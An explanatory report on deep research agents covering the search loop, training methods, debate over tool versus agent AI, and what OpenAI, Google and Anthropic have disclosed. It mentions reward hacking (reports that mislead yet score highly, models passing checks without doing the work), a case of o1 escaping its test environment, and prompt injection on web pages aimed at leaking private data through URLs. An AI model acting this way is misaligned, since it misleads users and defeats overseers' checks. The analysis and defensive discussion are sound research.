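# Deep research agents: how AI systems became agentic at open-ended information work

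## What is a deep research agent, and in what sense is it an agent?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web and reads what it finds over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software lets the model use a search engine, open web pages and often run small calculations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a running time of 5 to 30 minutes when it launched its version in the post *Introducing deep research* (2025). Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the developer documentation for a rival product, gives a time of under 20 minutes for most tasks and a limit of 60.

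People use deep research agents for market analysis, literature reviews, policy questions and choosing a car. Calling them agents is a claim about how they do this work, and it is easiest to understand by following one request.

### One request, from question to report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent with publicly released code, data and model, and tests it on 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants. One question concerns a change in the gene CACNA1A, which medical databases link to a rare inherited form of migraine. The change might stop the gene's protein from working, give the protein a harmful new activity, or produce a faulty protein that interferes with the healthy copy. Knowing which effect it has helps a physician determine whether the patient is a candidate for antisense therapy, which uses short synthetic strands to alter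 how cells read a gene.

Suppose the physician makes a looser request, to compare the treatments that might suit a patient with this variant. It is unclear whether this means approved or experimental drugs, and what evidence would count. Google's agent has an optional mode that first returns a research plan for the user to edit or approve. The physician might remove a section on the history of the diagnosis and ask the agent to cover experiments on patients' own cells. This mode is off by default, so the agent ordinarily starts its research without clarifying the request.

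Then the loop begins. Shao and colleagues define it with four actions. The model can think, which means writing out reasoning or a plan. It can call a tool, by writing a search query or the address of a page. It can answer, which ends the run, and within the answer it can cite, which means attaching to a claim a mark that points to a source. At step $i$ the model receives all the text so far, $s_i$, and produces an action $a_i$ together with its content $\zeta_i$:

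$$(a_i, \zeta_i) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which gives every possible continuation a probability, and $\theta$ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the action is a tool call, the surrounding software runs it, gets back some text $o_i$, and adds both the call and the result to the record:

$$s_{i+1} = s_i \oplus \langle a_i, \zeta_i, o_i \rangle$$

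The other actions have no $o_i$, so the software adds only what the model wrote. The model then receives the longer text and produces the next action, and this repeats until it produces an answer. In the physician's case, the first search might find the name of the migraine, and the second query might pair that name with "clinical trial". No programmer could have written the second query in advance, because it includes a name found by the first search.

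Shao and colleagues print one of their agent's runs step by step, and it illustrates the loop well. The question was how "narrow" and "broad" approaches to corporate social responsibility reporting differ. The model first wrote a four-part plan and searched for the question's key phrases. It then wrote a short assessment of each useful source, noted what was missing (the wording of the recognised reporting standards), and wrote a new query about one of those standards. At that stage it wrote that it should run at least four searches. After three, it wrote that a paper defining the two terms directly would be ideal but that the sources it had were sufficient, and it moved on to the report.

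The citations in that report are also just text that the model produced. One of them cites a source for the claim that a broad approach targets a broader audience, but the retrieved passage says only that the choice of approach depends on views about scope and audience. Readers can use a citation to find where to check a claim, but they can't assume that anyone has checked it.

Agents vary widely in how many times they repeat the loop. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, Shao and colleagues' agent averaged 4.3 tool calls per question, while Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system from Alibaba, averaged 23. Google estimates that its standard agent makes about 80 search queries for a typical request, and that the more thorough version makes up to 160.

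### How this differs from a chatbot answer and from a fixed pipeline

An ordinary chatbot reads the question and writes a reply in a single pass. A slightly more capable system first runs one search on the user's question and gives the model the top results. The model can't look for better information in either case, even if what it has doesn't answer the question.

Shao and colleagues' results suggest that adding the loop fixes this for some tasks but not others. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, search tools and the loop without any further training. On short factual questions, its average score rose from 26.8 with the one-search arrangement to 47.5, but on four benchmarks of long answers it fell from 36.5 to 31.9. After training for the job, the same model averaged 65.6 on the long answers. So the loop makes agentic behaviour possible, but a model may use it poorly.

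A fixed pipeline also takes many steps, and from the outside it can look just like an agent. The difference is whether a programmer or the model decides the order of the steps. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls a system a "workflow" if its models and tools follow predefined code paths, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. For the physician's question, a programmer might write a workflow that searches for the variant, summarises the ten best papers, searches for treatments, summarises again and fills in a template. The model does the reading and writing at each stage, but if the first search shows that the variant has been reclassified as harmless, the program still searches for treatments.

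Ai2 ScholarQA, a literature-review system from the Allen Institute for AI, collects all its search results before it starts to write and doesn't search again. Shao and colleagues asked it to name, in fewer than ten words, the two scientists who first isolated a particular soil bacterium. Because the pipeline writes cited reports, it returned a short one, which gave the names and then added a second sentence about a different species and a different scientist.

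Pipelines can still perform as well as agents or better, though. On scientific literature, the subject it was built for, ScholarQA scored 87.7 against 88.3 for Shao and colleagues' trained agent, but it fell well behind on health questions (32.0 against 52.8) and general topics (36.1 against 45.4). *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared hand-built workflows with a version in which the model chose its own steps, using the same tools and underlying model for both. The hand-built workflows usually did better, and the self-directed version cost more to run. The comparison didn't test the effect of training a model to choose its steps well, but it is a reason not to assume that a more agentic system is better. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies a different weakness in pipelines, which is that each new kind of task needs its own.

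Many developers build systems out of several "agents", in which one model instance plans, another writes queries, a third retrieves documents and a fourth drafts the text. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains a single model to do everything, points out that these agents may have fixed roles and follow instructions at every step. Such a system can therefore be a pipeline, and less agentic than a single model with a search tool.

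### Five markers of agency

Agency in this sense is a matter of degree, and an observer can judge it from the record of what a system did. Five behaviours count towards it: choosing its own steps, revising its plan when it finds new evidence, persisting, deciding when to stop, and delegating. A model "chooses" or "decides" only in the sense that the surrounding program left a step open and the model's output determined it.

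Shao and colleagues' agent shows the first marker in its use of tools. It had a general web search, a page reader and a search engine for scientific papers, with no rule about when to use each. It used the paper search 90% of the time on scientific questions, and web search and page reading about 55% of the time on general ones. The reporting-standards run shows revision, because the second query followed from a gap in the first results. OpenAI says its own system similarly learned to backtrack and react to what it found.

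The clearest sign of persistence was accidental. During training, Shao and colleagues' account with a search provider ran out of credit, so searches returned errors, and the model made more tool calls because it kept retrying.

The model decides when to stop, but only within limits set by the developers. It ends its run by producing an answer, and in the printed example it did so after fewer searches than the number given in its own notes. The developers' limits were ten tool calls in Shao and colleagues' tests and an hour in Google's product.

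Delegation is the least common of the five markers. Shao and colleagues' agent does everything itself in one growing text. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), another survey, reports that both universities and companies are moving towards hierarchical systems, in which a planning model coordinates others. This counts as delegation to the extent that the planner works out the subtasks from the question at hand. Anthropic describes a system that does this but classifies it as a workflow. Because the boundary between workflows and agents is blurry, it makes sense to ask how many of the markers a system shows, and how strongly, before arguing over the label.

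At the opposite end of the scale, a tool-like system produces one output per request, and a person or a fixed program decides the sequence of steps. Deep research agents can show most of the five markers while working on a request, but they behave like tools between requests. A person supplies the question, and the system returns one report and does not look for another question to work on.

None of the markers implies lasting goals, self-interest or consciousness. In Shao and colleagues' definition, the record starts with the request and ends with the report, and nothing in the loop carries an aim over to the next task. A model can retry a failed search without having anything at stake, because training that scored finished reports highly could be enough to produce retrying. An observer can check for all five markers in a log of tool calls without taking a view on whether the model is conscious.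 Anthropic itself describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment.

### How training shapes the loop

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the reasoning, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer. The printed run about reporting standards is an example. Developers train agents on trajectories in two main ways, and often use both, one after the other.

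In imitation training (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to reproduce examples. Shao and colleagues had GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI, work through thousands of questions with the same kinds of tools, and kept about 16,000 of the resulting trajectories. If GPT-5 followed a vague first result with a search for laboratory studies of the variant, training made the small model more likely to write a similar query in a similar situation. Imitation is good at teaching the format of a tool call and the habit of working in steps. However, the model only learns to copy another model's actions, and its training includes no score for whether those actions helped answer the question.

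In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times (eight, in Shao and colleagues' case), each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts at the gene question open the right laboratory study and the other six stop at a summary page. If those two get higher rewards, the model becomes more likely to do whatever they did differently, although nobody has shown it the right search. When the question has a known answer, such as the year of a film's release, a program can calculate the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one.

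A report is usually graded against a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the physician's question might give three points for correctly stating what the variant does to the protein and two for citing a study on patients' cells, and deduct points for recommending a treatment without evidence. Human experts can't read the many thousands of attempts produced in a training run, so a second language model, called a judge model, receives the report and a criterion and returns a score. In Shao and colleagues' setup, the judge gave zero, a half or one for each criterion. On their four long-answer benchmarks, imitation training raised the small model's average from 31.9 to 53.9, and reinforcement learning against rubrics then raised it to 65.6.

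It is not obvious how reinforcement learning can work for reports. It needs a number for every attempt, and a comparison of treatments has no answer key. Two good physicians could read the same two reports and prefer different ones. Shao and colleagues observe that people rarely spell out what they want from a long answer and that checking one often takes outside, up-to-date information. Yet OpenAI says that it trained its deep research model by reinforcement learning from start to finish, and that the model learned to plan and backtrack in the process. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for the same product, the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers, which a grader could mark automatically, to open-ended ones with rubrics. Perhaps the model picked up its agentic habits on the questions with known answers and carried them over to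 the reports, or perhaps the rubrics were good enough to teach them directly. The system card does not give the proportions of each kind of task, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

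## Why might hard-to-grade work keep AI systems tool-like?

Because open-ended reports have no answer key, one might expect AI systems that write them to stay tool-like. No single author defends this whole line of argument, but people who write about AI training and AI risk have defended or attacked each part of it. It has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward.
2. Hard-to-grade work offers no reliable reward.
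3. Developers must therefore train models for such work by imitation.
4. Imitation yields systems that produce plausible text and do not pursue results.

If all four hold, a model that writes reports should sound like a researcher but be bad at the research itself, which includes dropping a plan when the first search undermines it. A person or a fixed program would have to set the steps and their order.

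Premises 1 to 3 are about which training methods work on which tasks, and only premise 4 is about agency. Someone could accept the first three and still think that imitation produces agents, or reject them and still expect AI systems to stay within narrow limits.

### Can developers reward work that has no answer key?

The least controversial premise is that reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, but a reward can be unreliable in two ways. The first is random error. Suppose a grader compares pairs of reports and picks the better one 90 times out of 100. Ninety comparisons push the model towards better work and ten push it away, a net push of 80. If the grader is right only 55 times out of 100, the net push is 10. Random errors make training slow and expensive, but the model still moves in the right direction. The second is bias, which is worse, because a grader that prefers long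 reports will teach the model to write long reports.

A reliable check can also stop being reliable. Takase's *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes a paper on coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen team, which concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable. A more capable model is also better at passing the check without doing the work.

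It is less clear whether hard-to-grade work lacks a reliable reward. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* equates being able to check solutions with being able to build a training environment. Under his "verifier's law", the more easily people or programs can check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank.

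The physician's comparison of treatments fails the first condition on this list because good physicians can disagree about it. It can also be slow to check, as Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A judge model makes the checks fast and lets thousands run at once, but its scores may not match a good specialist's.

Still, "no reliable reward" is a stronger claim than Wei's. His law is a matter of degree, and he points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a maths competition, or a set of tests for a program, they can check any number of attempts with little effort. A rubric works the same way, though it covers only the criteria its writer thought of. According to *Asymmetry of Verification*, a post on the blog of the investment firm Founder Collective, Wei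 co-created OpenAI's deep research system, so he presumably doesn't think his law rules out training AI to write open-ended reports.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues similarly, in a text that Willison (2025) quotes, that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. A deep research agent can restart a question as often as its developers like, and each attempt takes minutes, so only the reward is a problem. Long-range forecasting and government policy are harder to practise because their results may take decades to appear. Success at deep research therefore would not show that the same methods work for policy.

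Even without a reliable reward, imitation isn't necessarily the only method left. For tasks that nobody can verify, a longer extract from Karpathy's text on the blog hsu.cy (2025) lists both "weaker means like imitation" and generalisation, the hope that skills from checkable tasks carry over to the rest. The four-premise argument leaves out generalisation, though Karpathy himself doesn't sound confident about it (he adds "fingers crossed").

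Developers could also score the steps of the work instead of its result, as Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun propose in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (also published as *The spectrum*, 2022). Their example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for candidate papers, and checks whether each one describes a randomised trial on similar people. The reviewer discards papers that fail and, if none remain, relaxes the question and searches again. Even when nobody knows whether the final answer is right, a person can judge whether each step was sensible, and developers can train on those judgements.

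Scoring a system's steps instead of its final reports does not require a fixed pipeline. Ought suggests that the system could break the task into steps as it goes, because people can demonstrate and judge that subtask too. Such a system would show several of the markers of agency without anyone scoring its final reports. There is some evidence that scoring steps works in mathematics, where OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that it gave a more reliable reward model (a model trained to score attempts). OpenAI said it did not know how far the result would extend to other fields. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to train on outcomes instead, because developers can almost always improve a given measure by training the whole system on it directly.

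The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks premise 3 is backwards. Standard supervised training needs a correct output for the model to match. For many tasks, people can't write one but can recognise a good result. In those cases, Gwern argues, developers have to use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. For example, a physician who couldn't write the ideal comparison of treatments might still be able to tell which of two drafts is better. I think this is a good reply to the claim that fuzzy work requires imitation, but it works only if people or judge models can recognise quality well enough, and premise 2 is that they can't.

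### Does imitation produce tools or agents?

Gwern's essay, first published in 2016 and expanded since, is mainly a reply to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool displays the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software.

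Karnofsky's reasoning concerns what programmers can choose to build, not how hard the work is to grade. He also draws the line between tools and agents in a different place from the five markers. He allowed that a tool might use a fixed set of safe actions to collect data, such as queries to Google, and that programmers might gradually drop human review of those actions. By his test, a deep research agent that runs 80 searches and then displays a report could still be a tool, even though it chooses its own steps, revises its plan and decides when to stop.

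However, one of his reasons for trusting tools applies less well to these systems. He wrote that Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver because it isn't trying to maximise any single parameter. Reinforcement learning on reports favours whatever scores highly, and a misleading report could score highly.

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools. One is economic, because a person who approves every step limits how fast the system can go. Approving each of the roughly 80 queries in a typical run of Google's agent, at 15 seconds apiece, would take 20 minutes, longer than most of its runs. The other is that choosing actions makes a system better at finding things out. A medical trial that can stop early when the results are clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size, and an agent can similarly focus its searches where it is most uncertain.

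Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by not acting, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The need for that data may partly explain why hand-built workflows can beat a model that chooses its own steps without being trained to do so.

Gwern directly contradicts premise 4 on imitation. A later addition to the essay says that GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict text, could imitate agents surprisingly well, and that imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data. But Gwern also points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of recovering from them. A model that learned only from those records may therefore fail when something unusual happens.

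Premise 4 is fairly plausible if the model imitates finished reports, but much less plausible if it imitates trajectories, which include the failed searches and changes of plan behind a report. A finished report leaves these out, so a model that copies finished reports learns what a report looks like.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also treat imitation as a possible and dangerous source of agency, because a model could pick up human goals and self-preservation from human text. They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that answers questions with probabilities. To keep agency out, they would fix the training objective independently of the system's effects on the world, and ask for predictions about an imagined setting in which the system doesn't exist or has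 no influence. They believe such a system could help design experiments without reinforcement learning. If they are right, AI can do at least some open-ended intellectual work without agency, but developers would have to design for that deliberately.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives a reason to expect limited systems even if developers use reinforcement learning. He argues that practically all useful tasks have natural limits of scope and duration, and that AI can perform them as services. In reinforcement learning, rewards guide training, but the resulting system need not seek rewards or even be an agent. Translating a document takes a lot of knowledge about the world but no plans for the future. A deep research agent that stops after one report fits his description well.

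Critics doubt that limiting an AI system's task limits its behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case where OpenAI's o1 model, given a narrow task, got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Drexler himself repeats an older version of this worry, that a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess might want to turn everything into chess-playing machinery. Some of the limits on deep research agents come from caps on time and tool calls, so their restraint between requests is weak evidence of how they would behave if training alone shaped them.

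### Two meanings of "verifiable subgoals"

One popular answer to the tool-like argument is that hard-to-grade jobs contain verifiable subgoals that developers can reward. Rewarding subgoals can refer to two quite different training methods.

In the first method, developers use checkable tasks as separate exercises. The model might have to find the year in which a laboratory first tested a certain gene variant in patients' cells. The reward depends only on that year, and the model never writes a report. Wei's example is BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing hundreds of websites but whose answers are much quicker to check. Reports remain as hard to grade as before, and the exercises improve them only if the skills carry over. The exercise doesn't reward deciding what a physician needs to know or weighing conflicting studies.

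In the second, the model writes the whole report and a grader scores parts of it. The grader might check whether the report correctly states what the variant does to the protein, and whether the cited study supports that statement. This rewards the model for doing the actual job, so it doesn't have to transfer skills from another task. But a report can pass every check and still be bad, for instance if each fact is correct but the recommendation doesn't follow from them.

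Training on separate exercises challenges the idea that without a reliable reward, a model must learn by imitation, because the model learns by reinforcement on those exercises. Scoring parts of the report challenges the claim that there is no reliable reward. Both methods differ from Ought's proposal, in which a person might approve a search because it was sensible to try, even if it found nothing.

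### Five explanations of where the agency comes from

Deep research systems do choose their own steps, so either the argument is wrong or it has been misapplied to them. There are at least five possible explanations, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could test.

1. *Checkable search tasks.* A model that gets a reward only for the right short answer does better if it keeps looking and tries new queries. If this is the source, a model that has practised only on such questions should also plan, revise and persist when someone asks it for a report. Removing the questions from its training should remove most of that behaviour.

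2. *Rewards on the report itself.* Ought described something close to this in 2022, using the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing. It learned the search strategies that led to highly rated final answers. On this explanation, a model with no short-answer practice should become more agentic as training raises its report scores, and its behaviour should follow the grading criteria. If the rubrics reward laboratory studies, the model should search for more of them, and it should search for fewer if the developers drop that criterion.

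3. *Carry-over from mathematics and code.* In a review of 2025 that Willison also quotes, Karpathy says that models trained on automatically checked puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth. If those habits carry over, a model with this training should use a search tool better than the same model without it, before either has practised searching. Checkable tasks would then be responsible for the agency, but they would not be subgoals of research.

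4. *Imitation of agents' trajectories.* Khire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, describes this as the first stage of training for AI systems that operate computers: people record themselves doing tasks, the model learns to predict their actions, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. This explanation predicts that the markers of agency will appear before any reinforcement learning. The model should also resemble its teacher in how often it searches and when it stops, and do worst in situations that the teacher's records lack, such as a search engine that returns only errors.

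5. *The scaffold.* The instructions around the model might tell it to plan, list what is missing and search again, and the model might simply comply. In that case, different models should behave alike in the same scaffold, and one model should behave very differently when the scaffold changes. The tool-like argument could then be right about the model, with the programmers supplying much of what looks like agency.

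These explanations can be true together, which makes them hard to separate. Shao and colleagues' agent learned from GPT-5's trajectories, then from rewards on its own answers, and it ran inside a scaffold throughout. Imitation also doesn't explain where GPT-5 got its own habits. OpenAI's statement that its model learned to backtrack through reinforcement learning fits either of the first two explanations, and it doesn't rule out a head start from mathematics and code. Telling the explanations apart requires changing one ingredient of the training or the scaffold while keeping the others fixed.

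## Which deep research products exist, and what is known about their training?

Outsiders can't test how training choices affect a commercial deep research product, because that would mean retraining the model. They have to rely on the companies' own accounts, which differ a lot in how much they cover. OpenAI described the training of its first version in some detail. Google has published a few sentences about its agent's training, and Anthropic wrote at length about its research system, but mostly about instructions and software. These accounts also go out of date, because the companies keep replacing the underlying models.

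### The products, 2024 to 2026

Google launched the first product called Deep Research in December 2024. OpenAI launched its own on 2 February 2025, and within weeks there were three products with the same name. Josh Tobin, who leads OpenAI's product with Isa Fulford, commented on the shared name in *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published about three weeks after OpenAI's launch.

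OpenAI's version ran on an early form of o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. Each report needed so much computing that OpenAI at first offered the product only to Pro subscribers, who could make up to 100 requests a month. In April 2025 it added a cheaper version based on a smaller model, o4-mini, and switched users to it once they had used up their allowance of the full version, so a "deep research" report could now come from either model.

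In February 2026 OpenAI replaced both with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. OpenAI does not name the model that writes the reports in *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page that was current in November 2026. It says only that deep research uses "the latest models" and that users can choose an older one.

Which model is newest depends on the date and on where in ChatGPT the user is. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users of the ordinary Chat tab began to get GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. By late November GPT-6.2 was arriving there, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). Deep research had also spread to ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming, where it can produce a presentation or a spreadsheet as well as a report (OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* date this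 to 9 September). Those products have their own list of models. None of these notices connects a particular model with deep research, but if it follows the newest model in each place, its default changed at least twice that autumn, and the same question could go to different models depending on where the user typed it.

Google has been more specific. Its December 2025 release, the first that outside developers could build into their own software, used Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026 Google replaced it with two agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe one as the fast, cheap option for a user who is waiting for the answer. The other, Max, is for background jobs, such as preparing reports on possible investments overnight for an analyst to use in the morning. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to paying subscribers in its app in October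 (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026), but that doesn't show that Deep Research uses it.

### What the launch scores measured

At launch, OpenAI reported that its model correctly answered 26.6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The company's earlier reasoning model, o1, had scored 9.1%. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the new training, because deep research also had a stronger base model and could browse the web and run Python, tools that OpenAI doesn't list for o1.

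The gain over the best previous system was smaller on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools. The model averaged 67.4% on a single attempt, compared with 63.6% for the previous system. OpenAI had blocked several sites where the answers had leaked before running the model. Combining 64 attempts at each question raised the model's average to 72.6%.

Ten months later, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, reported that Google's agent scored 46.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and 59.2% on BrowseComp. They also introduced DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of 900 hand-written tasks, on which the agent scored 66.1%. Each step in a task depends on the one before, and the agent has to find every item that belongs in the answer, so correctly naming eight of the ten companies that meet some condition does not complete the task.

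Both companies have since replaced the models that produced these figures. The figures also come from questions with checkable answers, so they measure only part of what a buyer of reports wants. For the reports themselves, each company cited its own private evaluation, which outsiders can't repeat. OpenAI said experts judged that its system had automated hours of difficult manual investigation, and Google published how often its April 2026 agents beat the December version in an expert comparison.

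In OpenAI's private evaluation, the model passed more of the expert tasks when OpenAI let it make more tool calls. Google similarly reported large gains on DeepSearchQA when it allowed more searches and reasoning steps. So at least in the makers' own tests, these systems made good use of additional steps. This bears on agency because a model that searched at random would find that hard to do.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its first version

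OpenAI's system card gives the most informative account of training that any of the three companies has published for its product. OpenAI says it built new sets of browsing tasks for research and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. From these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, and to use Python for calculations and graphs. It also learned to reason through large numbers of websites to find a specific piece of information or write a comprehensive report.

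A judge model that reasons before giving its score graded both the tasks with known answers and those with rubrics. A judge model is useful even when there is an answer key, because it can work out whether a differently worded answer agrees with the key. If the key has "April 1998" and the model writes "the spring of 1998, a month after the merger", a simple program would mark it wrong. However, a judge model can also make mistakes that a simple program would not.

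OpenAI lists writing reports among the skills that the February 2025 version learned through reinforcement learning, and describes a reward that could apply to report-writing. This is the best evidence from a commercial product against the claim that developers must use imitation to train models for hard-to-grade work.

The account leaves out most of the information needed to explain the model's behaviour. OpenAI does not give the criteria in its rubrics or say who wrote them. It also doesn't say whether every task with a rubric required a full report, and a rubric can grade a single paragraph just as easily. Fulford says in the interview that during training the team tried to make sure citations were correct. This suggests that some part of the process checked whether sources supported claims, but she doesn't say whether the check affected the reward or only the choice of training data.

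OpenAI trained deep research with the same reinforcement learning methods it had used for o1, and Fulford says much of the system's analytical ability comes from the training of o3. She says the project began about a year before launch, when training models to think before answering was working well in mathematics and science and the team wanted to try the same methods on browsing. Some of the system's agentic habits may therefore have carried over from mathematics and science.

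OpenAI also trained the model to ignore prompt injections, which are pieces of text written to hijack an AI system, such as an instruction on a web page to recommend a particular product. OpenAI tested the model before and after adding safety training and other protections. In the worst case, a test that included images, the attack put a random location into the final answer in five of 27 attempts before and one of 38 after. One of the protections is a software rule that stops the model from composing and opening arbitrary web addresses, because a malicious page could otherwise get it to send out private data inside an address.

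None of this shows how OpenAI trained later versions. Its February 2026 update to the launch post covers connections to other apps, searches restricted to trusted sites, and the ability to interrupt a run. OpenAI may have given GPT-5.2 the same specialised training as o3, or practice at searching may by then have become part of the ordinary training of its general models. The second possibility would fit a product that runs on whatever model is newest. The 2025 system card is evidence about the 2025 model, so applying it to a deep research report generated in late 2026 is guesswork.

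### Why OpenAI trained the whole process

Fulford and Tobin compare their approach with what Tobin calls a graph of operations, a fixed pipeline in which a programmer maps out the possible sequences of steps and uses a language model for some of the steps. The model may choose which branch to take, but only from branches the programmer has defined. Tobin had built agents this way at a startup before he rejoined OpenAI, and he found them quick to prototype but unreliable in real use.

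First, programmers can't foresee every situation, so the physician's workflow would keep looking for treatments for a harmless variant. Fulford makes the same point about research in general, and doubts that anyone could script behavior as flexible as what the model learns by practicing on live web pages.

The second reason, Tobin says, is that the models inside the graph are often poor at the decisions left to them, because their developers trained them on tasks that only resemble those decisions. A model trained to summarise papers and answer questions about them has had no practice at deciding whether ten papers are enough.

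End-to-end training is meant to solve both problems. The model carries out the whole task, and the score for the result affects every decision it made, including which query to write and when to stop. Tobin says the number one lesson of machine learning is probably that "you get what you optimize for", and concludes that developers should optimise directly for the outcome they want.

Fulford and Tobin both see some use for hand-written steps. Fulford thinks they make sense for a predictable workflow. Tobin would enforce firm rules in software rather than rely on training, for example if a system must never touch a certain database.

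Both give much of the credit to the training data. Tobin, who joined after the project began, says that the hard work of making high-quality datasets was one of the hidden keys to its success, and that data quality is probably the biggest factor in how good a model turns out. Reinforcement learning data are mainly tasks and ways of grading them, so high quality presumably means questions the model can't answer from memory or the first search result, with correct answer keys and rubrics.

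It is unclear whether the data also included examples for the model to copy. According to the summary Sequoia Capital published with the interview, the team "fine-tuned the model on carefully curated examples" of browsing tasks. That sounds like imitation training, but fine-tuning can mean any further training of an existing model, and in the interview Fulford speaks only of training on tasks. The term "end-to-end" doesn't rule out an earlier imitation stage, but none is documented.

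Fulford and Tobin know better than almost anyone how the product came about, but they were also promoting it when they gave this account, and they give no measurements comparing a graph with a trained model on the same tasks. The finding that hand-built workflows usually beat an untrained self-directed model doesn't contradict their account, because Tobin's claim is about trained models.

Tobin says that developers can now tune language models for any use "that you can define a reward function for". He therefore shares one premise with the argument that hard-to-grade work keeps AI tool-like, namely that reinforcement learning needs a usable reward. But he thinks, based on his own product, that one can be found for research reports.

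### Google's two phrases

In the December 2025 announcement, Haas and Basu Mallick say that Google specifically trained the agent to reduce hallucinations (invented facts) and "maximize report quality". They attribute its ability to navigate complex information to "scaling multi-step reinforcement learning for search".

In its announcement, Google says that it used reinforcement learning to train the model to search, which a developer can do entirely with questions that have known answers. Google also says that it trained for report quality but doesn't say how, so the announcement doesn't establish that it used reinforcement learning on reports. It might have used rubrics and a judge model, as OpenAI did, collected people's preferences between pairs of reports, or had the model imitate good ones. Rubrics are perhaps the most likely guess, given what OpenAI had described ten months earlier.

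The April 2026 announcement is vaguer. Haas and Tadepalli write that Google focused on "teaching" the agent to consult a wider range of sources and weigh conflicting evidence. "Teaching" could mean training or better instructions in the scaffold. They also say that Max is thorough because it uses more computation in each run for further rounds of reasoning, searching and refining the report. Some of the improvement over December may therefore have come from longer runs and a newer base model rather than from changes in how Google trained the agent to do research.

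### Anthropic's system and the role of prompts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent makes a plan and hands out subtasks to other copies of the company's Claude model, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic reports that this system did much better than a single agent in its internal tests. The team corrected the agents' behavior mainly by rewriting their prompts, the instructions each agent receives.

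Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching for sources that didn't exist. The team added rules about effort to the prompts: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Human testers also noticed that the agents chose pages designed to rank high in search results over academic papers, so the team added guidance on judging sources. A company that relied on reinforcement learning might instead have changed the reward in both cases.

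An agent's behaviour can depend on both prompts and training, however. Anthropic's instructions only worked because the Claude models could follow them, an ability that came from training the post doesn't describe. The post therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic also trained Claude to search. It does show that much of the visible behaviour, such as how many subagents the system starts, can come from the scaffold.

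Anthropic also used a judge model with a rubric covering factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use. OpenAI used this kind of grader to produce rewards, but Anthropic describes using it to test the system. The team started with about 20 questions, which was enough to see the effect of changing a prompt. Such a judge could in principle be used for training too, but the post is not evidence that Anthropic did this.

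### Other makers

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Elon Musk's company xAI launched rivals in February 2025. Two Chinese companies followed, Moonshot AI with Kimi-Researcher in June and Alibaba with Tongyi DeepResearch in September. Moonshot and Alibaba have described training their agents by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Their descriptions cover how the agents learned to search but not how they learned to write reports, a skill that may have carried over.

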